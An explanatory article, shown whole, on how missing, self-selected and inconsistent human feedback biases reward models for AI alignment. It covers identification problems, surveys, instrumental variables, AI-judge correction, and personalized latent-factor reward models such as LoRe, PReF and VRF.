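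It works under three assumptions. First, the ratings must come from a few latent factors plus noise. Second, the target user's factors must be a combination of the other users' factors, so that a mixture that fits the user's ratings of two films also fits the third. Third, given everyone's factors, the noise in a rating must average zero whichever cells are filled. This allows Dan to avoid romances because of his general tastes, but it rules out Eva rating a film only because she enjoyed it more than her tastes would predict. Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Nearest Neighbors*, an expanded version of the work, call this last assumption "fundamentally untestable" and say it has to rest on knowledge of how the data arose.

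The 2021 paper tested the method on simulated, noise-free rating tables of 80 users and 80 films. In one simulation, everyone rated 30 core films and otherwise only films from their favourite genre, so many observation probabilities were zero. The new method had a root mean squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.23 for the best weighted competitor and 0.29 for the same competitor without weights. The difference between 0.20 and 0.23 is well within the variation between runs. In the other simulation, all observation probabilities were above zero, and the unweighted competitor did slightly better than the new method (0.05 against 0.08). Across all their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that weighting was "not particularly effective", in line with Ma and Chen's results.

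The 2026 version adds confidence intervals for individual cells and a simpler algorithm. In its opening simulations, the method stayed accurate when the chance of observing a rating depended on the rating itself, while two weighted competitors did considerably worse. One of them, SoftImpute, was also among the weakest methods in the 2021 experiments, so it is easy to outperform. When some ratings had no chance of being observed, the new method had the lowest average error, but its error varied more from run to run.

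The main practical requirement is a block of cells in which the same users have rated the same items. Streaming services often have one, because nearly everyone has seen a few famous films and some services ask new customers to rate a fixed list. A chatbot's log has no such block if each response was written for a single reader. Its developer would have to create one by asking many people to rate the same responses.

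## What the recorded ratings alone cannot reveal

A model can match every rating in a log and still be badly wrong about what people want if populations with different preferences would produce the same log. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the kind the developer collects, combined with stated assumptions, would determine its value. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an AI judge that favours long responses. Without unbiased human labels, having the judge rate more responses makes the estimate of quality more precise but doesn't reduce its bias.

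### One log, many approval rates

The log from the earlier example contains 30 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down from 1,000 readers. We would expect these counts if 600 readers approve and 5% of them react, while 400 disapprove and 20% of them react. We would also expect them if only 300 approve and 10% of them react, while 700 disapprove and about 11.4% of them react. Every row below gives the same expected counts.

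| Readers who approve | Approvers who react | Disapprovers who react |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (3%) | 100% | 8.2% |
| 273 (27%) | 11% | 11% |
| 300 (30%) | 10% | 11.4% |
| 600 (60%) | 5% | 20% |
| 920 (92%) | 3.3% | 100% |

There are three unknowns: the approval rate q, the approvers' reaction rate a and the disapprovers' reaction rate b. The log supplies two equations:

q × a = 0.03

(1 − q) × b = 0.08

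For any q from 3% to 92%, some pair of reaction rates satisfies both equations. Data from more readers would make the estimates of 0.03 and 0.08 more precise but wouldn't narrow that range. The 890 silent readers don't supply a third equation, because their number is just 1,000 minus the number who reacted. Splitting readers by country or topic doesn't help by itself, since each group has its own three unknowns and two equations.

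The share of approvers, q, can be calculated by assuming how often approvers react relative to disapprovers. It is 27% if both groups react equally often and 60% if disapprovers react four times as often. Both assumptions fit the log perfectly, so no test of fit can show which is correct.

### What a second survey adds

Ecologists have the same problem when they survey each site only once. If they detect an animal at 30% of sites, it may live at 60% of sites and have a 50% chance of being detected where it lives, or it may live at 30% of sites and always be detected there. With one survey per site, they can estimate only the probability that the animal is present multiplied by the probability of detecting it where it is present, which is 0.3 in both cases.

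A second survey separates the two. If the animal lives at 60% of sites, ecologists will detect it twice at 15% of all sites and once at 30%. If it lives at 30% and they never miss it, they will detect it twice at 30% and once at none. The reasoning relies on sites where the first survey found the animal. It must live there, so the share of those sites where the second survey also finds it gives the detection probability:

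detection = share of sites with two detections / average share per survey = 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5

presence = average share per survey / detection = 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6

This calculation assumes that the animal is equally detectable wherever it lives, that one survey's result doesn't affect the other's, that the animal neither arrives nor leaves between surveys, and that nobody reports an animal that isn't there. The table shows what the same formulas give when each assumption fails. True presence is 60% in every row, and the basic detection probability averages 50%.

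| What goes wrong | Detected twice | Detected once | Estimated presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| Detection is 90% at half the occupied sites and 10% at the rest | 25% | 11% | 37% |
| After a find, the first team tells the second where to look, raising its chance to 80% | 24% | 21% | 50% |
| Animals move so much that presence in one survey says nothing about the next | 9% | 42% | 100% |
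| Each survey of an empty site has a 5% chance of a false report | 15% | 34% | 68% |

Ecologists could spot the shared directions, because the second survey would detect the animal at 39% of sites and the first at only 30%. In the other faulty cases, the wrong estimate fits both surveys exactly. A third survey would add a number to test the fit against, but some errors would remain invisible, because a site where the animal lives but can never be detected looks like an empty site after any number of surveys.

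The ecological models described earlier get their repetition from separate studies that could have recorded the same pair of species, so they depend on similar assumptions. A chatbot log usually has no such repetition, because one user reads each response and has one chance to react.

### Asking the silent users again

A developer could repeat the request to the 890 silent readers. Suppose approvers and disapprovers respond at the same rates as before, 5% and 20%. On average, the 570 silent approvers would then give 28.5 thumbs up, and the 320 silent disapprovers would give 64 thumbs down.

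Thumbs down fall by a fifth between the two requests, from 80 to 64, because a fifth of the disapprovers had already reacted to the first request. Their reaction rate must be 20%, so there were 80 / 0.20 = 400 of them. Thumbs up fall by a twentieth, so there were 30 / 0.05 = 600 approvers.

If only 300 readers approved, the second request would bring 27 thumbs up and 71 thumbs down instead. The second request has added the missing equations, so the expected counts differ, the approval rate is identified, and more data help. With 1,000 readers, the difference would be too small to distinguish from chance, since a count of about 28 typically varies by five in either direction. With a million readers, the developer would be comparing 28,500 thumbs up with 27,000, and chance could not account for the gap.

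The method is fragile, however. If approvers responded to the second request at 4.5% instead of 5%, the same calculation would give 207 approvers instead of 600. Adding the 400 disapprovers would account for only 607 of the 1,000 people. The developer could tell from the shortfall that an assumption had failed, but not which one, since readers who never respond to any request would also cause a shortfall.

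### People and behaviours with no ratings at all

Weighting cannot represent someone who never responds, because that person's observation probability is zero. It requires *overlap*, meaning that every relevant kind of case has some chance of entering the data. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users speak a language in which the company never asks for ratings, and 60% of the other users approve of its answers. Overall approval could be anywhere from 48%, if nobody in the missing fifth approves, to 68%, if everybody does. Reweighting the recorded ratings changes only the balance among users the company asked.

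If the model never produced a certain behaviour during data collection, such as a blunt correction, the data can't show how people would rate it. The reward model will still score a blunt correction if given one later, but the developer can't check that score against the recorded ratings.

Even when every group and every subject appears in the data, some combinations of the two can be missing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that users often write the prompts whose answers they rate, which makes the effect of the person hard to separate from the effect of the prompt. Suppose nurses write all the questions about drug doses and prefer short answers, while patients ask about symptoms and prefer long explanations. Short answers to dosing questions might be rated higher because of the subject or because nurses are the raters. Giving patients'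 ratings more weight wouldn't show which, because no patient has rated an answer about doses. The developer would have to have patients rate answers to some of the nurses' questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for targeted interventions of this general kind.

Twenty groups of users and 50 behaviours make 1,000 combinations to cover. Latent factor models can fill in some of the combinations that have no ratings, but only by assuming how the missing data are structured.

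### Ratings from people chosen by chance

Suppose the developer picks 200 of the 1,000 readers at random and requires each to rate the response before continuing. If 60% of readers approve, about 120 of the 200 will say so, with a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points. That result would rule out an approval rate of 30%, which even a million voluntary clicks could not do. The developer could then use the surveyed approval rate, q, to estimate the share of approving readers who click, a = 0.03 / q, and the share of disapproving readers who click, b = 0.08 / (1 − q).

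Asking a random sample of people for ratings tells us less if they can decline. Suppose 200 people are asked, only 120 answer, and 72 of those approve. The approval rate among those who answered is 60%, but the rate among all 200 could be anywhere from 36% to 76%, depending on the 80 who didn't answer. Making the rating compulsory narrows this range, but people in a hurry may then press whichever button closes the box.

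Responses can have different chances of being sampled, as long as the developer records those chances. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 responses are blunt corrections. A simple random sample of 1,000 responses would include about ten of them, and the typical error in their estimated approval rate would be about 15 percentage points. If the developer instead sampled 500 blunt corrections and 500 other responses, the typical error would fall to about two points for blunt corrections and rise only from 1.6 to 2.2 points for the others. To estimate overall approval, the developer would count each sampled blunt correction as two responses and each of the others as 198.

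An automatic classifier would probably have to identify the blunt corrections before anybody rated them. Its mistakes would make the sample less efficient but wouldn't bias the overall estimate, because each weight depends on the category the classifier assigned, even if that category is wrong.

Recorded chances also help with comparisons. In the earlier example of three replies, the tactful correction ranked above flattery only if blunt corrections made up more than a quarter of the responses that raters saw. With blunt corrections at 10%, flattery leads by six points in average win rate. If the developer knows the 10% figure and wants all three replies to count equally, it can increase the weight of comparisons with blunt corrections until they count for a third. The tactful correction then leads by about three points. The developer still has to decide which mix of opponents to aim for.

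LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. The site chooses the models, so its operator can know how likely each pairing was. Weights based on those probabilities can correct for uneven pairing, but they can't correct for visitors who read both answers and leave without voting. Frauen and colleagues warn that annotators may be less likely to rate especially difficult or lengthy examples, which can distort a ranking of models.

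### Invitations and random raters on Community Notes

Community Notes lets users of the social network X add context to posts that might be misleading. Like a recommender system, it fits latent factors to a table of ratings, and it favours notes that people with different points of view find helpful. Contributors mostly rate whichever notes they come across, but they are also prompted for ratings. Community Notes' *Needs Your Help ranking*, a 2024 documentation page, describes a tab that lists ten posts whose notes need more ratings, together with notifications requesting contributors' help. The stated aim is to make it more likely that people with diverse perspectives rate each note.

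These invitations broaden the pool but don't make it a random sample, because contributors still choose whether to respond. Community Notes has also announced a check for notes that are about to earn "Helpful" status but score significantly lower among randomly sampled raters. The check is meant to resist manipulation by coordinated groups, but it could also reveal ordinary self-selection. Community Notes publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, so outsiders can study the system far more closely than they can the feedback on a commercial chatbot.

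One simulation suggests that the Community Notes algorithm's results depend on which notes raters choose to rate. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) applied the algorithm to artificial datasets, each with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, in which every note and rater leaned to one side or the other. The simulation varied how often raters chose notes that shared their leaning. When they tended to choose notes from the opposite side, the algorithm suppressed fewer helpful notes and let through fewer unhelpful ones. Raters' choices made this difference even though the algorithm uses latent factors to estimate each rater's leaning. The simulation doesn't show how large the effect is on X, where nobody knows the true helpfulness of each note.

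### Changing the request at random

A company that doesn't want to make ratings compulsory can randomly vary how strongly it asks for them. This makes the strength of the request an *instrumental variable*, meaning it changes whether a rating is recorded but has no other connection to the rating.

Suppose a second group of 1,000 readers, chosen at random, gets a full-screen request instead of the usual small buttons. If 60% of approvers and 70% of disapprovers respond, the log will contain 360 thumbs up and 280 thumbs down. At least 36% of this group must approve and at least 28% must disapprove, so approval lies between 36% and 72%. Because the group was chosen at random, the same range applies to readers who saw the small buttons, apart from sampling error, so an approval rate of 30% is no longer possible.

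A weak instrument adds much less. If larger buttons doubled both reaction rates, the log would contain 60 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down, and approval could be anywhere from 6% to 84%. To get a single figure, the developer would have to assume a mathematical relation between people's opinions and their willingness to respond. If everybody answered a request for a rating, the developer could get a single figure without that assumption, so a compulsory random survey is the strongest possible instrument of this kind.

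The request must also leave opinions unchanged. A full-screen box may irritate people who were satisfied before it appeared, and their ratings would then reflect both the response and the interruption. Randomisation doesn't prevent this. A developer could reduce the risk by varying something less intrusive, such as the position of the buttons, but would probably get fewer extra ratings.

Alignment research has used instruments to address a related problem, confounding, in which a third factor influences both the text a model produces and the outcome of interest. *Aligning as Debiasing*, a 2024 paper by Yu Xia and colleagues that Frauen and colleagues cite, proposes an instrumental-variable framework for removing confounding during alignment. Removing confounding doesn't automatically recover ratings that people never gave.

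### Using human labels to correct an AI judge

An AI judge can compare every pair of responses, which removes most of the gaps in the table but fills them with the judge's preferences. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a smaller set of human labels to correct the judge. The judge labels the human set too, so that the method can measure how much the training loss changes when a human label replaces the judge's:

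corrected loss = average of (loss with AI label) − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The first average is taken over the large AI-labelled set and the second over the human-labelled set. If the judge always agreed with people, the second average would be zero. The structure resembles that of the doubly robust estimator from recommender systems.

The weight w accounts for the responses in the two sets coming from different language models. For each response in a pair, the method divides the probability that the AI-labelled set's model would write it by the probability that the human-labelled set's model would. It then multiplies the two ratios to get w. If the AI-labelled set's model is three times as likely as the other model to write one response and half as likely to write the other, w is 1.5.

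Suppose the judge picks the longer response in 62% of 100,000 pairs. On 1,000 pairs that people also labelled, it picks the longer response seven percentage points more often than they do, so the corrected estimate is that people prefer the longer response 55% of the time. If the judge and the people disagree on 9% of the shared pairs, this estimate is about as precise as one from 2,800 human labels alone. If they disagree on half the pairs, it is only as precise as one from 500, and the developer would do better to use the 1,000 human labels alone.

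Xia and colleagues apply the correction to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but still assumes the Bradley-Terry model. They also propose a method that drops this assumption and estimates how often people would prefer the trained model's response to a reference model's. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, both methods improved alignment scores and came close to the results of training on all the available clean labels. In some of these tests, the labels came from another model instead of people, so those tests show that the correction can recover the standard behind the labels, but not that it can recover human preferences.

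The method assumes that the human labels are accurate and that both sets draw their prompts from the same distribution. It also needs overlap, meaning that the model behind the human-labelled set must have some chance of writing each response being weighted. Otherwise, calculating the weight requires division by zero. If the human labels come only from users who chose to click, the correction will pull the judge towards those users' preferences.

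### How wrong an assumption can be before the answer changes

Without any of this extra information, a developer can still use sensitivity analysis to work out how much the conclusion depends on the unverifiable assumption. Frauen and colleagues recommend this for preference data, along with partial identification, which reports a range of possible answers instead of one.

For thumbs-up data, the unverifiable number is k, the disapprovers' reaction rate divided by the approvers'. The two equations for the log give

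approvers / disapprovers = k × (thumbs up / thumbs down)

For the log with 30 thumbs up and 80 thumbs down, the approval rate depends on k as follows.

| Assumed k | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 16% | 27% | 43% | 60% | 75% |

A developer who is confident only that k is between 1 and 4 can say only that the approval rate is between 27% and 60%, which is too wide a range for many purposes. The ranking of two responses by approval rate is easier to defend, because the log can reverse it only if k differs between them.

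Suppose the log above belongs to a blunt correction, and a flattering answer received 50 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. The flattering answer's ratio of thumbs up to thumbs down is about 2.7 times the blunt correction's, so the flattering answer stays ahead unless k for the blunt correction is more than about 2.7 times k for the flattering answer.

The developer can now investigate whether a 2.7-fold difference in k is plausible. If small random surveys of 20 other behaviours found values of k between 2 and 3, such a difference would look unlikely. If they found values from 1 to 6, the log would not be a safe guide to the order. Either way, evidence about k has to come from outside the log, and applying it to a behaviour that nobody surveyed requires another assumption.

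### Ratings that are present but wrong

Suppose all 1,000 readers rate the response, so no ratings are missing. If 600 approve, but 100 of the 400 who disapprove press thumbs up to be polite, the table will show 70% approval instead of 60%. Weighting and imputation can't correct this error, because both treat recorded ratings as true.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that people often contradict themselves even without a motive to be polite. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, whose 100 raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across the three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of raters' paired scores differed by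 more than 15 points.

PluriHarms found that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on the harmfulness of prompts. The accompanying 13-point figure needs more careful reading than the paper's summary suggests, because it is the difference in average harm ratings between the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If the halves gave equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

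In a simulation with panels of five raters, compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some prompts are close calls whose verdict might flip with almost any change of panel. A comparison with randomly chosen halves would show how many of the 17 are close calls.

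More consistent raters judged prompts more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency pushes the data towards permissive judgements. The rating scale may account for part of this pattern, because a rater who scores every prompt on a subject near 100 has little room to vary. If less consistent raters do hold more permissive views, removing them to correct the error from inconsistency makes the data missing not at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

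Developers can't easily avoid inconsistent raters by being selective about whom they recruit. Age, education, politics and psychological measures explained little or none of the variation in consistency among 97 PluriHarms raters. Repeating questions is a more direct way to check consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that if five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend putting at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, so that raters don't just remember their answer.

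Having raters judge the same responses again doesn't catch every error. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Both will pass a consistency test, and a reward model will treat their different readings of the question as different preferences. Interviews with raters or more specific instructions could reveal the problem, but more ratings under the same instructions would not.

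Raters may also consistently report something other than their own opinion. A rater who expects to be penalized for disagreeing with colleagues has a reason to guess the majority's answer. High agreement would then show that raters predict one another well, and minority opinions would be missing even though every cell in the table was filled.

Distress is another possible but untested source of error. People who spend weeks reading abusive or frightening text may start to prefer different responses. If colleagues on the same project shifted in the same direction, averaging their ratings wouldn't cancel the change. A company could test this by randomly assigning raters to either disturbing or ordinary work for a period and having everyone rate the same neutral comparisons before and after. Both groups would get tired and gain practice, so a difference between their changes would suggest that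 the disturbing material had an effect.

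## Reward models that give each rater latent factors

When the data record who made each comparison, a developer doesn't have to pool all raters into one score, but training a separate reward model for each rater would take too many ratings. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only on one simulated rater's comparisons needed more than 500 of them to perform well. Several research groups use latent factors instead. A network gives each response a few scores, and each rater has a set of weights for combining them.

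### Several scores and a set of weights

For rater i and response x (together with its prompt), the personal score is

r(i,x) = Σ w(i,b) × R(b,x)

The sum runs over a few basis scores R(1,x), R(2,x) and so on, which all raters share. The weight w(i,b) is how much basis score b matters to rater i. The probability that rater i prefers x to y is σ(r(i,x) − r(i,y)), as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

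Suppose a concise answer has basis scores of 2 and 0, and a warm answer has 0 and 2. For a rater with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the answers score 1.5 and 0.5, so she chooses the concise one 73% of the time. A rater with the weights swapped chooses it 27% of the time. In practice, the basis scores have no labels such as "concise" or "warm".

The table of Ana, Ben and Chloe's ratings had the same structure, but each response had its own number, and those numbers can't be used to score a response that nobody has rated. Here a network calculates the basis scores from the text, so it can score new responses too.

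Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from an existing reward model and remove its last layer, which leaves 4,096 numbers describing each prompt and response. A trainable matrix converts these into the basis scores. Training adjusts the matrix and every rater's weights together to minimise

Σ (1/n(i)) Σ −log σ(r(i,chosen) − r(i,rejected))

The outer sum runs over raters, the inner sum runs over rater i's comparisons, and n(i) is the number of those comparisons. Each rater's weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. The researchers chose the number of basis scores, from 2 to 50, by checking which worked best on held-out data. For a new rater, they keep the matrix fixed and fit only the weights, which takes nine free numbers when there are ten basis scores.

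### Starting from a table of raters and comparisons

Learning the basis and the weights together is unstable, because the best basis depends on the weights and the best weights depend on the basis. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied widely between training runs with random starting values. Their method, PReF, finds a better starting point in four steps:

1. Make a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. Enter 1 if the rater chose the first response and 0 if the rater chose the second.
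2. Apply singular value decomposition, which finds the few factors whose products best reproduce a complete table. This gives starting weights for each rater and starting numbers for each pair.
3. Train a network to predict each pair's numbers from its text.
4. Adjust the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights.

Step 2 needs a value in every cell. One of the two datasets had this, because all 84 simulated raters judged the same 100 pairs, but in the other only about 3% of the cells were filled. For such tables the published algorithm uses "an approximation for sparse matrices" and doesn't specify what the empty cells contain. Standard software often treats empty cells as zeros, but in this table a zero already means that the rater chose the second response. If PReF does this, its starting factors will partly reflect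 how many comparisons each rater made. Step 4 uses only recorded comparisons and can correct poor starting factors, but it doesn't model why the other cells are empty.

The gaps probably did little harm in this experiment, because the researchers randomly sampled 50 simulated raters for each pair. They had wanted to use the real ratings in PRISM, which come from 1,500 people in 75 countries. But PRISM's participants didn't all judge the same responses, so the researchers had GPT-4o simulate the participants from their survey answers. They call the learning problem ill-posed without several people's judgements of the same pair, which most public datasets lack. Bose and colleagues did train on PRISM's real ratings, but their method has to treat responses with similar embeddings as partial substitutes for shared responses.

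For each question to a new rater, PReF selects the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict from the rater's answers so far. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. This selection is harmless if the rater answers every question, because the choice of each question then depends only on recorded answers, so the unobserved ratings are missing at random.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science and engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer answered 15 questions, then compared 15 personalised responses with GPT-4o's standard ones. The personalised responses won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. Because they were revisions of the standard responses, some of their advantage may come from the revision itself rather than the personalisation.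 Comparing them with revisions tailored to somebody else would settle this.

### Larger adjustments and uncertain weights

A few weights may be too few to capture a person's tastes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, let each rater change the inside of the network. They build on low-rank adaptation, a common technique that leaves a network's original weight matrix alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. In their version, all raters share one of the thin matrices:

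change for rater i = B × W(i)

B holds the shared directions of change, and W(i) determines how rater i uses them. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix and the rank of 32 used in the experiments, W(i) has 131,072 numbers, whereas LoRe gives each rater at most 50.

The method therefore needs much more data from each person. The researchers' error bound has three terms. The first shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, the second shrinks only as each rater supplies more, and the third remains unless the shared directions can represent everybody's preferences. The researchers tested the method on the five most prolific workers in TL;DR, a dataset of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,373 training comparisons from each worker and no new raters. Accuracy on Llama-3 8B was 74.65%, against 73.25% for the best earlier method.

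*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem of raters who have supplied very little data. Its method, VRF, describes each rater by a normal distribution whose mean represents the rater's tastes and whose variance represents the uncertainty about them. An encoder network turns each comparison into such a distribution, and VRF combines these distributions, giving more weight to those with lower variance. For example, if one comparison yields a mean of 0 with a variance of 1, and another yields a mean of 1 with a variance of 4, the combined distribution has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.8.

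Each basis score has a distribution too, and VRF gives most weight to the basis scores whose distributions are closest to the rater's. It then makes its prediction less confident if the basis scores disagree. Suppose two basis scores have equal weight, and one favours the first response by 3 while the other favours the second by 1. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of choosing the first response, but VRF predicts 65%. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 2.7 percentage points with this method and 8.4 with a single shared score.

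The spread can miss contradictions between a rater's comparisons, which might make the rater hard to predict. If two comparisons give estimates of −2 and 2, each with a variance of 1, the combined variance is 0.5, the same as if the estimates agreed. A rater who contradicts himself therefore looks like someone with firm, moderate tastes, unless the encoder has already given the individual comparisons a wide spread.

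### Accuracy for familiar and new raters

The usual test is how often a model gives the rater's chosen response the higher score in comparisons left out of training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Bose and colleagues reported these results, with accuracy for raters in the training data first and for new raters second.

| Dataset | Training raters / new raters | Comparisons from each new rater | One shared score | LoRe |
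|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 1,000 / 1,000 | 9 | 86.3% / 86.4% | 94.3% / 93.3% |
| TL;DR | 20 / 20 | 50 | 63.2% / 64.3% | 66.2% / 66.7% |
| PRISM | 643 / 643 | about 4 | 64.0% / 61.0% | 71.0% / 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM figures are for its most diverse raters, and the TL;DR figures are for 150 comparisons per training rater. The largest gain for new raters, ten points on PRISM, is the most surprising because it comes from about four comparisons per person. PersonalLLM is an easier test for this kind of model because its simulated raters score responses with a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, and a weighted sum is the form LoRe assumes.

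Lee and colleagues ran LoRe again alongside their own method, with these results on the same three datasets.

| Dataset | One shared score | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated) | 90.3% / 90.5% | 89.4% / 88.6% | 95.6% / 95.1% |
| TL;DR | 61.5% / 60.4% | 62.3% / 61.0% | 63.3% / 62.4% |
| PRISM | 60.0% / 60.2% | 60.4% / 59.7% | 62.1% / 61.6% |

LoRe's ten-point advantage for new PRISM raters disappears in the study by Lee and colleagues. The two studies prepared the data separately, and Lee and colleagues started from a small general language model instead of an existing reward model. Model size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because using a model 13 times larger raised VRF's accuracy on PRISM by less than a point. Starting from a model already trained on preferences may matter more. LoRe's benefit on real raters therefore depends heavily on the set-up. VRF's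 gain over a shared score is only one to two points on the real datasets.

In the PersonalLLM re-run, PReF's accuracy was 94.4% for raters in its training data but 81.1% for new raters, below the shared score. High accuracy for training raters is therefore weak evidence that a basis will suit other people.

### What rater weights do about selection

Rater weights can remove the error that comes from pooling people with different tastes. In the earlier example, two populations produce identical anonymous data, but a developer could tell the populations apart with several comparisons from each identified rater. Every rater in the first population would choose b over a about two thirds of the time, while in the second, half the raters would choose b almost always and the other half a third of the time.

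Sharing a basis also helps people who rate rarely, since their few comparisons need to determine only a few weights. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also learns a common starting point for everybody's weights and adjusts it with each rater's own comparisons. The weights of someone with two comparisons will probably stay close to that starting point, so it matters whose preferences shaped it.

None of these methods estimates the chance that a comparison enters the data, so a user's voting habits can look like preferences. Suppose a user prefers the shorter of two answers exactly half the time, but votes on 40% of the comparisons where she prefers the shorter answer and 10% of the rest. Short answers will win 80% of her recorded votes. A factor model will then give her weights that favour short answers, and neither more votes nor a test on held-out votes will reveal the mistake.

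The choice of raters also limits the basis. PReF's loss counts every comparison equally, which gives frequent raters more influence. LoRe's loss divides by n(i), so a person with ten comparisons has as much influence as a person with a thousand. But this weighting can't correct for people excluded from the data. Before training LoRe, Bose and colleagues dropped TL;DR workers with fewer than 50 comparisons and PRISM participants with fewer than six conversations, about one in seven.

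*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that the observed raters must differ in ways that reveal the directions that matter for individual recommendations. Suppose all the training raters dislike blunt corrections, and LoRe learns two basis scores that put a blunt correction 1 and 2 points below a flattering answer. Any weights LoRe allows will then put the blunt correction between 1 and 2 points below the flattering answer. Even if a new rater chose the blunt correction a hundred times in a row, the model would still predict at most a 27% chance that he picks it.

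*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) allows negative weights, which LoRe does not. A negative weight could represent this rater's love of bluntness, but it would also reverse the effect of everything else that the basis score measures. If the score is also higher for accurate responses, the model would predict that he prefers inaccurate ones.

### When people's aims shape their prompts

Even with a varied pool of raters, a factor model can learn the wrong preferences if different raters ask about different things. In the earlier example, nurses asked about drug doses and preferred short answers, while patients asked about symptoms and preferred long ones. A factor model can fit this pattern in two ways. It can give nurses and patients different weights on length, or give everybody the same weights on a basis score that favours short answers about doses and long answers about symptoms.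 Both versions match every recorded choice, but they make opposite predictions for a patient who asks about a dose.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect using Anthropic's public preference data, in which the raters who judged helpfulness made ordinary requests and those who judged harmlessness tried to provoke harmful answers. They used an augmented version of the data, with simulated judgements of every pair of responses for both helpfulness and harmlessness, to vary ρ, the share of training examples in which the aim matched the type of prompt. Aim and prompt type always match at ρ = 1, as in the original data, and are unrelated at ρ = 0.5.

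They trained three reward models and told each one which aim applied:

- The base model received the aim as an extra input.
- The multihead model used one shared description of the text and a separate output for each aim, much as LoRe would with two known types of rater.
- The adversarial model added a second network that tried to guess the aim from the shared description, and training penalised descriptions that made this easy.

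At ρ = 1, every training example matched the pattern, and all three models were accurate on new examples that also matched it. On mismatched examples, such as a provocative prompt judged for helpfulness, all three scored just below 55%, barely better than guessing, because training had included no such examples. Accuracy on mismatched examples rose as ρ fell. The multihead model then did significantly better than the base model, and the adversarial model did better still, especially when few training examples were mismatched.

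Real factor models have a harder task because they must infer the raters' aims from the same comparisons that those aims have already influenced. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters to explain their choices or using background information about the raters.

Qualities of the responses can be entangled in the same way. In another experiment, the researchers made simulated choices depend one quarter on truthfulness and three quarters on following instructions, then varied the correlation between these qualities in the training data. At a correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 in the full dataset, accuracy was 67.8% on similar data but 59.7% on test data with a negative correlation. With uncorrelated training data, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%. A score in a shared basis may therefore not distinguish truthfulness from following instructions if it is learned from responses that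 nearly always do both.

### Choosing how much each rater counts

A chatbot that adapts to each user can use that user's own weights, but a developer who trains one model for everybody must decide how to combine the individual rewards into one.

Suppose a factor model has correctly estimated two types of rater. Type A raters score a flattering answer 1 point above a tactful correction, and type B raters score it 2 points below. Type A supplies 90% of the comparisons and makes up 80% of the raters, but only 60% of users.

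| Rule | Weight on type A / type B | Combined score for flattery minus tact | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison counts equally | 90% / 10% | +0.7 | Flattery |
| Every rater counts equally | 80% / 20% | +0.4 | Flattery |
| Every user counts equally | 60% / 40% | −0.2 | Tact |
| Every user has one vote | 60% / 40% | not used | Flattery |

The model's estimates are the same in every row. Moving from raters to users corrects for who joined the pool if the type B people who rated responses resemble the type B people who didn't. Whether to average scores or count votes is a question of fairness, which preference data can't settle.

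Averaging also assumes that a one-point difference in score means the same thing for every rater. In a Bradley-Terry model, a rater who chooses consistently gets larger score differences than one who often changes his mind. A careful rater with mild preferences could therefore count for more than a hurried rater with strong ones. LoRe limits such differences by making each rater's weights add up to 1, but setting this limit also means deciding how much strong preferences should count.

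Other rules protect minorities. According to Liu and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues sorted individual reward models into groups and trained the system to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. This requires measuring how well off each group is relative to the others, but raters' comparisons show only differences between responses for the same person. A developer therefore has to choose a common zero point, for example by scoring every response relative to the current chatbot's answer.

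*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* replaces a fixed average with a democratic filtering stage and a jury of personal reward models. The developer still has to decide whose models can be on the jury, and someone who has never rated anything has no personal reward model to include.

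## Reward models that estimate who gives feedback

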